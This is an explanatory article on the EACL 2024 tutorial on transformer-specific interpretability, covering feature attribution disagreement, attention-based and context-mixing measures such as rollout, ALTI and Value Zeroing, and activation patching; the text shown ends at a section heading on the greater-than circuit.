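# Transformer-specific Interpretability: the EACL 2024 tutorial

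## The tutorial and its case against general-purpose methods

"Transformer-specific Interpretability" was a three-hour tutorial on how to find out why transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, produce the outputs they do. Five researchers taught it on the afternoon of 21 March 2024 in St. Julian's, Malta, at EACL, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They were Hosein Mohebbi and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University, and Jaap Jumelet, Michael Hanna and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam. Zuidema leads InDeep, a Dutch project on interpreting deep learning models for text and sound that runs from 2021 to 2026 across five universities. Mohebbi, then a doctoral student, was also part of the project.

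In *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, their abstract in the conference proceedings, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) wrote that the afternoon tutorial was for computational linguists who had not kept up with interpretability research. They reported that people outside the field kept asking them which techniques would help with practical tasks such as monitoring training or compressing a model. They assumed a basic knowledge of transformers and some experience with PyTorch, and said that most of the material would come from other laboratories.

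The programme that Mohebbi and colleagues posted ran from 14:00 to 17:30. It opened with half an hour on model-agnostic methods, which work on many neural network architectures. It continued with a lecture on context mixing (the flow of information from one token's representation into another's) and a session in which participants could run prepared notebooks, which combine text with working code. After coffee, it had a lecture on circuits (small subnetworks that account for a model's behaviour on one task), a second notebook session and half an hour of open discussion.

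Mohebbi and colleagues found only two similar tutorials in the Association's history: *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, which Yonatan Belinkov, Sebastian Gehrmann and Ellie Pavlick gave at ACL 2020, and *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models*, which Hassan Sajjad and colleagues gave at NAACL 2021. They wrote that both had taught general model-agnostic techniques, whereas theirs would question those techniques and "mark the next chapter". Wiegreffe (2024) drew a less sharp distinction in *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*, listing the EACL 2024 and NAACL 2021 tutorials side by side at the head of a session on understanding transformers.

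### How a transformer works

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The small version of GPT-2, a language model widely used in this field, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. In the notation used here, $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i^{0}$ is the vector at the start.

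Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and several attention heads do this side by side. Every head has its own learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, with which it computes three vectors from each token's current vector $x_i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To update token $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and converts the results into shares that sum to one:

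$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $j$ for token $i$. If a head compares a token with two others and the scaled scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and another matrix, $W_O$, converts the sum to the size of the token's own vector. In models like GPT-2, token $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in models like BERT, which read a whole passage at once, it can attend to all of them.

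The other part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there:

$$a_i = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h, \qquad x_i^{\ell} = a_i + \mathrm{FFN}(a_i)$$

The index $h$ runs over the heads. The formulas omit the steps that rescale the vectors between operations. Researchers call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Every head and every feed-forward network adds to it, so the final vector is a sum with one term per component, and much of what the tutorial taught relies on separating those terms. An output matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each word the model could produce next.

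### Probing, feature attribution and behavioural studies

The first lecture covered methods that need none of this detail. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to see whether it can read some property from them. One might collect $x_i^6$ for several thousand nouns, label each noun singular or plural, and fit a linear classifier. If the classifier labels new nouns correctly, grammatical number is readable at layer six.

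Probing is a general-purpose method, even though it looks inside the model, because a probe needs only vectors, which any neural network supplies. Mohebbi and colleagues list it first among the model-agnostic techniques whose limits they meant to expose. One limit is that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself, whatever the vectors contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, on the tutorial's reading list, checks for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. A worse problem is that the vectors can encode a property that doesn't affect the output. *Amnesic Probing*, also on the reading list, tests for this by removing the property and checking whether the model's predictions change.

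Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Take a classifier that calls "The film was not good" negative. Occlusion deletes "not", runs the model again and records how far the score moves. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, which recurs in every study below, adds up such gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

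$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the coefficients as feature scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages the change in output from adding a feature to every possible subset of the other features.

Behavioural studies vary a model's input in a controlled way without examining its internals. A standard example gives a language model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. If the model assigns "are" the higher probability, it has not been misled by the singular noun "cabinet" next to the verb, but the test cannot show how it avoided the error.

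### The disagreement studies

Mohebbi and colleagues complained that these approaches give conflicting results and are not stable across domains. The studies behind these complaints vary a good deal in what they can support. The three that follow all concern feature attribution, and none tests a probe or a behavioural study.

Only one of the three examined a transformer. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text token by token in both directions. They trained three copies of each on five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs, and applied five attribution methods to 500 test examples per copy. They also ranked tokens by attention, using the raw weights for the BiLSTM and, for DistilBERT, attention rollout, a method that Zuidema had helped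 to devise for combining attention weights across layers. Agreement was the average Kendall rank correlation between two methods' orderings of the tokens, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Some of the results for SST-2, a set of single sentences from reviews, and MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, were these:

| Methods compared by Neely and colleagues | BiLSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BiLSTM, MNLI | DistilBERT, MNLI |
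|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

DeepLIFT is a gradient-style method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input. Grad-SHAP, based on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, based on DeepLIFT, both approximate SHAP. On DistilBERT, only methods with a shared implementation agreed even moderately. A correlation of 0.05 means that two methods put a given pair of tokens in the same order about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

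This is weaker support for the tutorial than it looks, for two reasons. First, DistilBERT is deeper than the single-layer BiLSTM and was pre-trained, so either difference could explain the drop in agreement without anything specific to transformers. Second, Neely and colleagues argued against judging explanations by their agreement. In one of their examples, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01 because the methods ordered the unimportant words differently. They doubted that a single correct ranking of tokens exists, and warned that attribution methods "may look deceptively problematic, even if they are not". They advised having people check explanations against intuition for the use at hand, but an explanation can match intuition without matching what the model computes.

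The other disagreement paper in the tutorial's abstract, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), does not study transformers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They then ran six attribution methods on models for tabular data, news text and photographs: logistic regression, two kinds of tree ensemble, a feed-forward network, an LSTM (the one-directional relative of the BiLSTM) and an image network called ResNet-18. On news text, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words at the same rank. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring whole regions of an image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of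 the input) had one of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

That fits the complaint about domains. Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong in the neural network as in logistic regression, which suggests that complexity, rather than the transformer's design, may explain some of Neely's result. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of participants in a follow-up study settled disagreements by ad hoc rules or did not know how to settle them, but that figure is based only on the 14 who said they met disagreements at work.

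### An impossibility theorem

The reading list for the lecture added a result of a different kind, which does not depend on comparing methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can learn from an attribution how a model behaves near a given input, for instance whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's chances. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline:

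$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

A feature attribution method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The idea of the proof is visible with a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$. Draw one curve that rises at $x$ and another that falls at $x$, both passing through the same point. Far away from $x$, bend the curves until their averages over the baseline are equal. The two models now receive exactly the same score and behave in opposite ways where the user is looking. Linearity extends the construction to many features. For any test that uses only the attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

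$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the worst-case rates at which the user correctly recognises each of the two behaviours. Guessing at random already achieves equality.

The theorem is a worst-case result over every model in a rich class, and a network trained on real data might behave better. The paper therefore also reports tests on ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. Integrated Gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. Again, none of the networks was a transformer. The theorem also assumes continuous inputs. According to the paper, it should carry over to rich discrete ones, but applying it to language means deciding whether the input is a token or the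 vector that represents it.

Their remedy is awkward for the tutorial because it is hard to think of a more model-agnostic method. They recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, and assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect reliance on the watermark more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms.

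### Attribution on speech models

The best evidence for the presenters' view came a year later, in a paper that two of them, Mohebbi and Alishahi, co-wrote. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen et al., 2025), written with funding from InDeep, tested attribution methods on wav2vec2, a transformer for speech. It examined only their reliability, meaning whether a method gives the same answer twice, and not their validity, meaning whether it picks out the features that matter.

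They fine-tuned the model with nine random seeds on three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and classifying the intent of a spoken command by its action, object and location. Accuracy was 99 per cent or higher throughout. For each of the 36 pairs of seeds, they measured the overlap between the top fifth of the attribution scores on the same recording. Two random rankings would share about a fifth of those positions.

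For most combinations of method and task, the overlap stayed below 0.6. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent, reaching about 0.7 in one condition on the gender task, while LIME was often barely above the shuffled baseline. Averaging the scores over whole words did not help, which surprised Shen and colleagues. Changing the input one whole word at a time did help, but only for spoken commands, where a few particular words decide the answer. Shen and colleagues suspect that the fine-grained scores are tiny and noisy because neighbouring slices of sound carry much the same information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on a different kind of model, has results consistent with this. It proves that linear attribution fails even on simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for scoring features in groups.

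The speech study assumes that nine models with nearly identical predictions use the same parts of the recording, which may not be true. Where at least one model made a mistake, the models from different seeds agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.36 on the gender task and 0.52 to 0.68 on the others. Some of the low overlap could therefore reflect real differences between models. The paper's conclusion is also narrower than the tutorial's. The paper calls for attribution methods tailored to speech and does not test any method tailored to the transformer.

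### Does disagreement favour transformer-specific methods?

If two attribution methods are meant to measure the same thing but rank the words of a sentence in opposite orders, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and it gives no reason to expect that a method built on attention heads or value vectors would do better. If low agreement counts against general-purpose methods, it also counts against attention rollout, the one transformer-specific method in these studies. On DistilBERT, rollout's correlations with the five attribution methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. The attribution methods' correlations with one another ranged from 0.00 to 0.29, excluding the two pairs with shared implementations.

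Agreement depends on the model as well as the methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can adjust during training. A better test than agreement would use cases where the right answer is known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, which is on the tutorial's reading list, plants a misleading cue in the training data and checks whether attribution methods find it. Settling the matter would require applying the same test to both families of methods.

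A stronger argument for transformer-specific methods holds even when attribution methods agree. Attribution treats the model as a function from input to output, so it cannot show at which layer information from one word reached another, or which attention head carried it. Finding that out requires examining the model's internal components.

In *Explain AI Models*, a tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Zhang, Lakkaraju and Adebayo (2025) grouped interpretability into three branches, which attribute a model's behaviour to its input features, its training data or its internal components. They held that the branches "differ primarily in their perspectives rather than techniques". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the position paper they ask people to cite, makes the fuller case.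 Two of its authors, Tessa Han and Himabindu Lakkaraju, had also worked on the disagreement study with Krishna, and they drew a different lesson from it than the Malta presenters did.

That lesson includes an explanation of why attribution methods conflict. Eight well-known methods, including occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients, approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. They differ in how they define "near" and how they measure error. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input, while occlusion measures the effect of deleting part of it, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong.

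Zhang and colleagues sort attribution techniques into perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Their table puts the circuit methods from the tutorial's third lecture in the same rows as older methods. It groups path patching, which replaces a signal between two components, with occlusion. It groups attribution patching, which estimates the effect of such replacements from gradients, with plain gradients. The table includes none of the context-mixing measures from the second lecture, so the claim that transformer-specific methods are related to older ones is best supported for circuit methods.

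Methods that share techniques also share their problems. Occluding one feature at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together, and altering one attention head at a time has the same limitation. Choosing a baseline is another shared problem. Neely and colleagues used a padding token, Shen and colleagues used silence, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with each feature at its minimum. Replacing an attention head's output requires the same kind of choice about what to put in its place.

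## Measuring how tokens influence one another

The second lecture covered how much each token's vector takes from the other tokens at a given layer, a question that feature attribution leaves open. Mohebbi and colleagues planned to start with attention weights, which seem to answer this question because every attention head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. They would then explain the reasons to distrust these weights and teach a series of measures meant to improve on them. Two of those measures, attention rollout and Value Zeroing, were the presenters' own. Mohebbi, Zuidema and Alishahi devised Value Zeroing with Grzegorz Chrupała.

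### What attention weights show

The base version of BERT has 144 attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each head as a simple grammatical classifier that links each word to the other word with the largest attention weight. On newspaper sentences with annotated syntax, one head linked determiners such as "the" to the right noun 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for always choosing the next word. Another matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for the best fixed distance. No head did well on grammar as a whole. The best found 34.5 per cent of all links, not far above the 26.3 per cent found by always choosing the next word.

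In layers 6 to 10, however, more than half of the attention went to the separator, a token with no content that marks the end of each passage. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a 128-token input would together receive about 1/64 of it. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. In the head that matched objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Gradients supported this explanation by showing that, from layer 5 upwards, changing the attention to separators barely changed BERT's output.

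Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a large weight can do so little. The value vector that it scales may be short. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors, after the matrix $W_O$ has transformed them, have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second one of length 0.40, so the ranking reverses. Their norm-based measure is this length:

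$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j\|$$

They applied it to Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had released. For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the large weights mostly fell on short vectors and the separators contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also discounted common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length, meaning rarer words tended to have longer vectors, but only 0.06 with attention weight.

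### The dispute over attention as explanation

Clark and colleagues looked for patterns across many sentences. Researchers have argued since 2019 about a separate question, whether attention weights explain a single prediction. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the debate. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace started it by reporting that attention weights correlated poorly with both gradient scores and the effect of leaving words out. They also shuffled the weights inside trained models and found that the prediction rarely changed. They reasoned that the weights cannot explain a prediction if very different weights give the same one.

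Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter accepted the poor correlations but rejected the shuffling test. A network learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so training would not have produced a model with shuffled weights. A fair test would retrain the model. They added that attention could be "an explanation, not the explanation", since several accounts of one prediction may be equally faithful.

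Later studies gave each side some support. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing the words with the highest attention flipped a model's decision less often than removing those with the highest gradients. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues found that altering the attention weights did little harm when a model classified a single text, but considerable harm when it translated or compared two texts. Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data while penalising attention to pronouns and similar words. The models kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer showed it, and people who saw the maps thought the models were unbiased. This proves that attention can be trained to mislead, but not that it usually does.

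The dispute leaves much about transformers unsettled. Bibal and colleagues list 22 works with a named architecture, and only nine include a transformer. Many of the rest studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. The critics also tended to judge attention by comparing it with gradients or LIME, whose reliability is also in doubt. Bibal and colleagues concluded that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

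Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) later tested transformers directly in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They replaced the attention weights each head would have computed with a fixed average of that head's weights over many texts. They did this in the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, froze the models, and trained a classifier on top for each of six tasks. Performance fell by 8 per cent on average when every head was fixed, but hardly fell when only half were. The drop was larger in the better models.

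The size of the drop varied widely around the average. In the base version of RoBERTa, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31, while the score for finding names fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. Tokens still need information from one another, and a fixed matrix provides it by mixing them in the same proportions for every text. When Hassid and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the score for finding names dropped to 0.55. Mixing therefore matters a great deal even where the weights specific to a sentence do not, which is a reason to measure the mixing itself.

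### Following attention through the layers

Attention weights have another defect, which grows with depth. By the sixth layer, the vector at the position of "cabinet" already contains information from the words around it, so a large weight on that position does not mean that "cabinet" itself mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They averaged the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{\ell}$, gave half of each token's new vector to the residual connection, and multiplied the layers together:

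$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each token keeping its own vector. In an example with three tokens, A, B and C, and two layers, the first layer leaves A as all A, makes B 0.4 A and 0.6 B, and makes C 0.2 A, 0.1 B and 0.7 C. In the second layer, C takes 0.1 from A's position, 0.3 from B's and 0.6 from its own. A's share in C is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.34, and B's is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24. The raw second-layer weights were 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so rollout reverses their order.

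Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with six layers and vectors of 128 numbers, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared rollout with blank-out, a form of occlusion that replaces each word in turn with a placeholder. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with blank-out was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. The advantage nearly vanished on DistilBERT, a pre-trained model, where the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each word. Its correlation with blank-out was about the same as rollout's (0.70), but its computation time grows with the fourth power of the length of the text, and few researchers use it.

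Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested it. They extended their norm-based measure to take in the residual connection and the rescaling step that follows attention. For each token they compared the vector $c_i$ that comes from the other tokens with the vector $s_i$ that comes from the token itself:

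$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|s_i\|}$$

Rollout assumes a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio was considerably lower in the models tested, which means that each layer mostly preserves its input.

Generative models pose a further difficulty for rollout because their tokens attend only backwards. The first tokens of a text collect attention simply because more tokens can attend to them, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would need a correction for this. *AtMan* (2023) reports an attempt to adapt rollout to a generative model. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. The result agrees with the warning, but it deserves some caution because the paper was proposing a competing method.

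Recent papers that use attention rollout limit their claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses terms such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the actual changes in the model's vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats rollout as a close readout of how an image transformer routes information, but notes that it does not account for which class the model favours.

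### Distances instead of lengths

The length of a contribution can mislead too, because vectors may cancel out. Say that three tokens contribute the vectors (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 2). Their sum is (1, 2). The two longest contributions have almost wiped each other out, and most of what remains comes from the shortest. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore looks at how close each contribution $T_{ij}$ lies to the output $y_i$ of the attention part of the layer:

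$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1$$

ALTI uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences along each dimension. In the example, the distances are 6, 7 and 1, so the third token has the most influence. ALTI converts the distances into shares that sum to one, giving the nearest vectors the largest shares, and combines the shares across layers by rollout.

GlobEnc, by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, keeps the lengths but adds the effect of the second rescaling step in each layer before applying rollout. DecompX, from the same group, drops rollout. It carries a separate vector for each input token through the whole network and replaces the feed-forward part with a linear approximation.

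### Value Zeroing

All these measures except DecompX pass over the feed-forward network, which holds most of a layer's parameters. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, found a simple way to include it. To measure how much token $i$ takes from token $j$ in a layer, they set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, run the rest of the layer as usual, and compare the new output for $i$ with the original one:

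$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(x_i^{\ell,\neg j},\; x_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{\ell,\neg j}$ is the output for token $i$ without the value vector of token $j$. The score is 0 if the direction of the output vector does not change. Zeroing only the value vector leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged, whereas deleting token $j$ would also remove its key and cause the head to redistribute its attention among the remaining tokens.

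To test the method, they needed sentences in which one word determines the answer. They took 4,276 from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts, and hid the word that has to agree with another, the cue. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do", and the cue was "pictures". BERT chose the right form 96 per cent of the time, or 99 per cent after fine-tuning on half of the sentences. All the tests below used the other half.

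If BERT gets the answer right, a good measure should show the hidden position drawing on the cue. Raw attention gave the cue less than random scores did. Value Zeroing gave it more than any other context-mixing measure in every layer, and the same held for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues then checked whether the layers in which a measure gave the cue most weight were also those in which a probe could best read singular or plural from the hidden position. Finally, they combined each measure's scores across layers by rollout and compared them with blank-out. The rank correlations for BERT were these:

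| Measure | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blank-out, pre-trained | Blank-out, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based (2020) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based with residual and rescaling (2021) | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
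| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing scores highest in every column, but its lead is smaller than the table suggests. The probing correlations compare only BERT's twelve layers, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 could easily be chance. The probing comparison also leaves out rollout for GlobEnc and ALTI, although both methods were designed to use it. Value Zeroing may have an advantage in the blank-out test because both procedures work by removing something, yet its correlation is only 0.31. The clearest result is negative and concerns Zuidema's earlier method, which combines attention weights by rollout. Its correlation with blank-out was 0.71 on the small model of 2020 but −0.10 on pre-trained BERT, both on grammatical agreement.

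The table also bears on a disagreement with Kobayashi and colleagues. Adding the residual connection and rescaling to their measure made it more complete, but it then seemed to show BERT ignoring the cue. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues attribute this to the residual connection, which is so large that it outweighs everything else, even though what it carries is already a mixture from earlier layers. The two groups seem to be measuring different things. The ratio $r_i$ describes how much a layer changes a token's vector, while Value Zeroing compares how much each of the other tokens contributes to that change.

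The presenters planned to run the context-mixing notebooks in Google Colab, a browser-based service. The teams that developed the norm-based measure and Value Zeroing have also published their own code.

### French homophones

The most convincing use of these measures is on speech. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a system that transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" needs context, here the plural article "les", to get the ending right. For *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings with such words from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences. In 720 of them, an article or other determiner showed whether a noun was singular or plural, and in 257 a pronoun showed this for a verb.

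The study compared two designs. XLSR-53 and XLSR-1 have only an encoder, which turns sound into vectors that the system converts to text. Whisper, tested in three sizes, adds a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time and can attend to the encoded sound and the text so far. All five models had transcribed the cue and the ambiguous word correctly in every recording. A spoken word covers about 19 encoder time steps on average, so the team zeroed the value vectors of all the cue's steps together and averaged the effect over the ambiguous word's steps. Copies of the models with random weights served as a baseline.

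In XLSR-53, the cue contributed most in the middle layers, notably 10, 12 and 15. In Whisper's encoder, it contributed little more than in the random copy, except for a slight rise in a few late layers of the medium-sized model. It contributed strongly in the decoder, through the text already written. Value Zeroing and the norm-based measure largely agreed on this, while raw attention was nearly uniform. Probes gave similar results for the encoders, with grammatical number becoming much easier to read around layer 10 in the XLSR models and at layer 20 in the medium-sized Whisper. The probes were no help for the decoder, since they scored highly even on random weights, presumably because the number can be read from the written word itself.

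A test on the input confirmed the difference. Silencing the cue in the recording sharply lowered the XLSR models' confidence in the right word but hardly affected Whisper's. Whisper's confidence fell when the team blanked out the cue in the text it had already generated. This ordinary occlusion test would have revealed the difference between the two designs without any measure of context mixing. The transformer-specific measures also showed in which layers the mixing happened.

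Each sentence had only one cue, so the expected answer was unusually clear. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses Value Zeroing on text to compare how different cues in the context shape a target word's vector.

### No ground truth, and no verdict on the output

Nobody knows the true amount of mixing between two tokens, so every test of these measures relies on a substitute. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues acknowledged that they had "no gold standard of what happens inside a model", so they used three substitutes. Agreement sentences are a sensible choice because grammar dictates the cue, but a measure that finds the cue in them may still fail where several words each matter a little. Value Zeroing also has the problem of choosing a baseline. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,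 warn that setting activations to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. However, they report that context-mixing methods combined by rollout have done well against gradient and perturbation methods on faithfulness benchmarks for text classification.

A measure of mixing may also show that half of one token's vector comes from another token without showing whether that half affected the prediction. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this with ALTI-Logit, which first computes how much each vector adds to the logit of the predicted word and then uses ALTI to divide that amount among the input tokens. In the paper's illustration, two vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ =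 6.

They tested this on GPT-2 and other generative models, using sentences in which grammar or context determines which earlier word is relevant. ALTI-Logit ranked that word higher than gradient and erasure methods did, and so did a simpler version that ignores mixing and credits each vector entirely to the token at its position. The two did about equally well overall, though ALTI-Logit was better mainly where the relevant word was far from the prediction. So most of the gain over the general-purpose methods came from splitting the logit into the contributions of the model's parts, and less came from measuring how the tokens had mixed.

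## Finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour

ALTI-Logit divides up a prediction without changing anything inside the model. The third lecture covered the more direct approach of altering one component while the model runs and checking the effect on the output. Hanna, one of the presenters, had recently co-written a study of how GPT-2 compares years, which has become a test case for several later methods.

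### The model as a graph

Every attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to each one is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. One can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output. The final edges lead to the logits. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks.

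A circuit is the part of this graph whose edges the model needs for a given behaviour. The basic tool for finding these edges is activation patching.

### Activation patching

Activation patching starts with a pair of prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The corrupted version has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so nothing in it favours "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

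The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, stores its activations and records the metric, say 3.0. On the corrupted prompt the metric is 0.5. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the stored output from the clean run. If the metric rises to 2.5, the recovery score is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - 0.5}{3.0 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

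Copying that one head's output restores 80 per cent of the difference between the two prompts.

Many circuit studies instead copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and measure how much the result worsens. The two methods can give different results when two heads do the same job, since restoring either head may be enough to recover the answer, but corrupting either one alone may have no effect.

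The replacement value matters too. Value Zeroing, from the second lecture, uses zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. So they used averages over the sentences with unrelated names instead.

### The greater-than circuit

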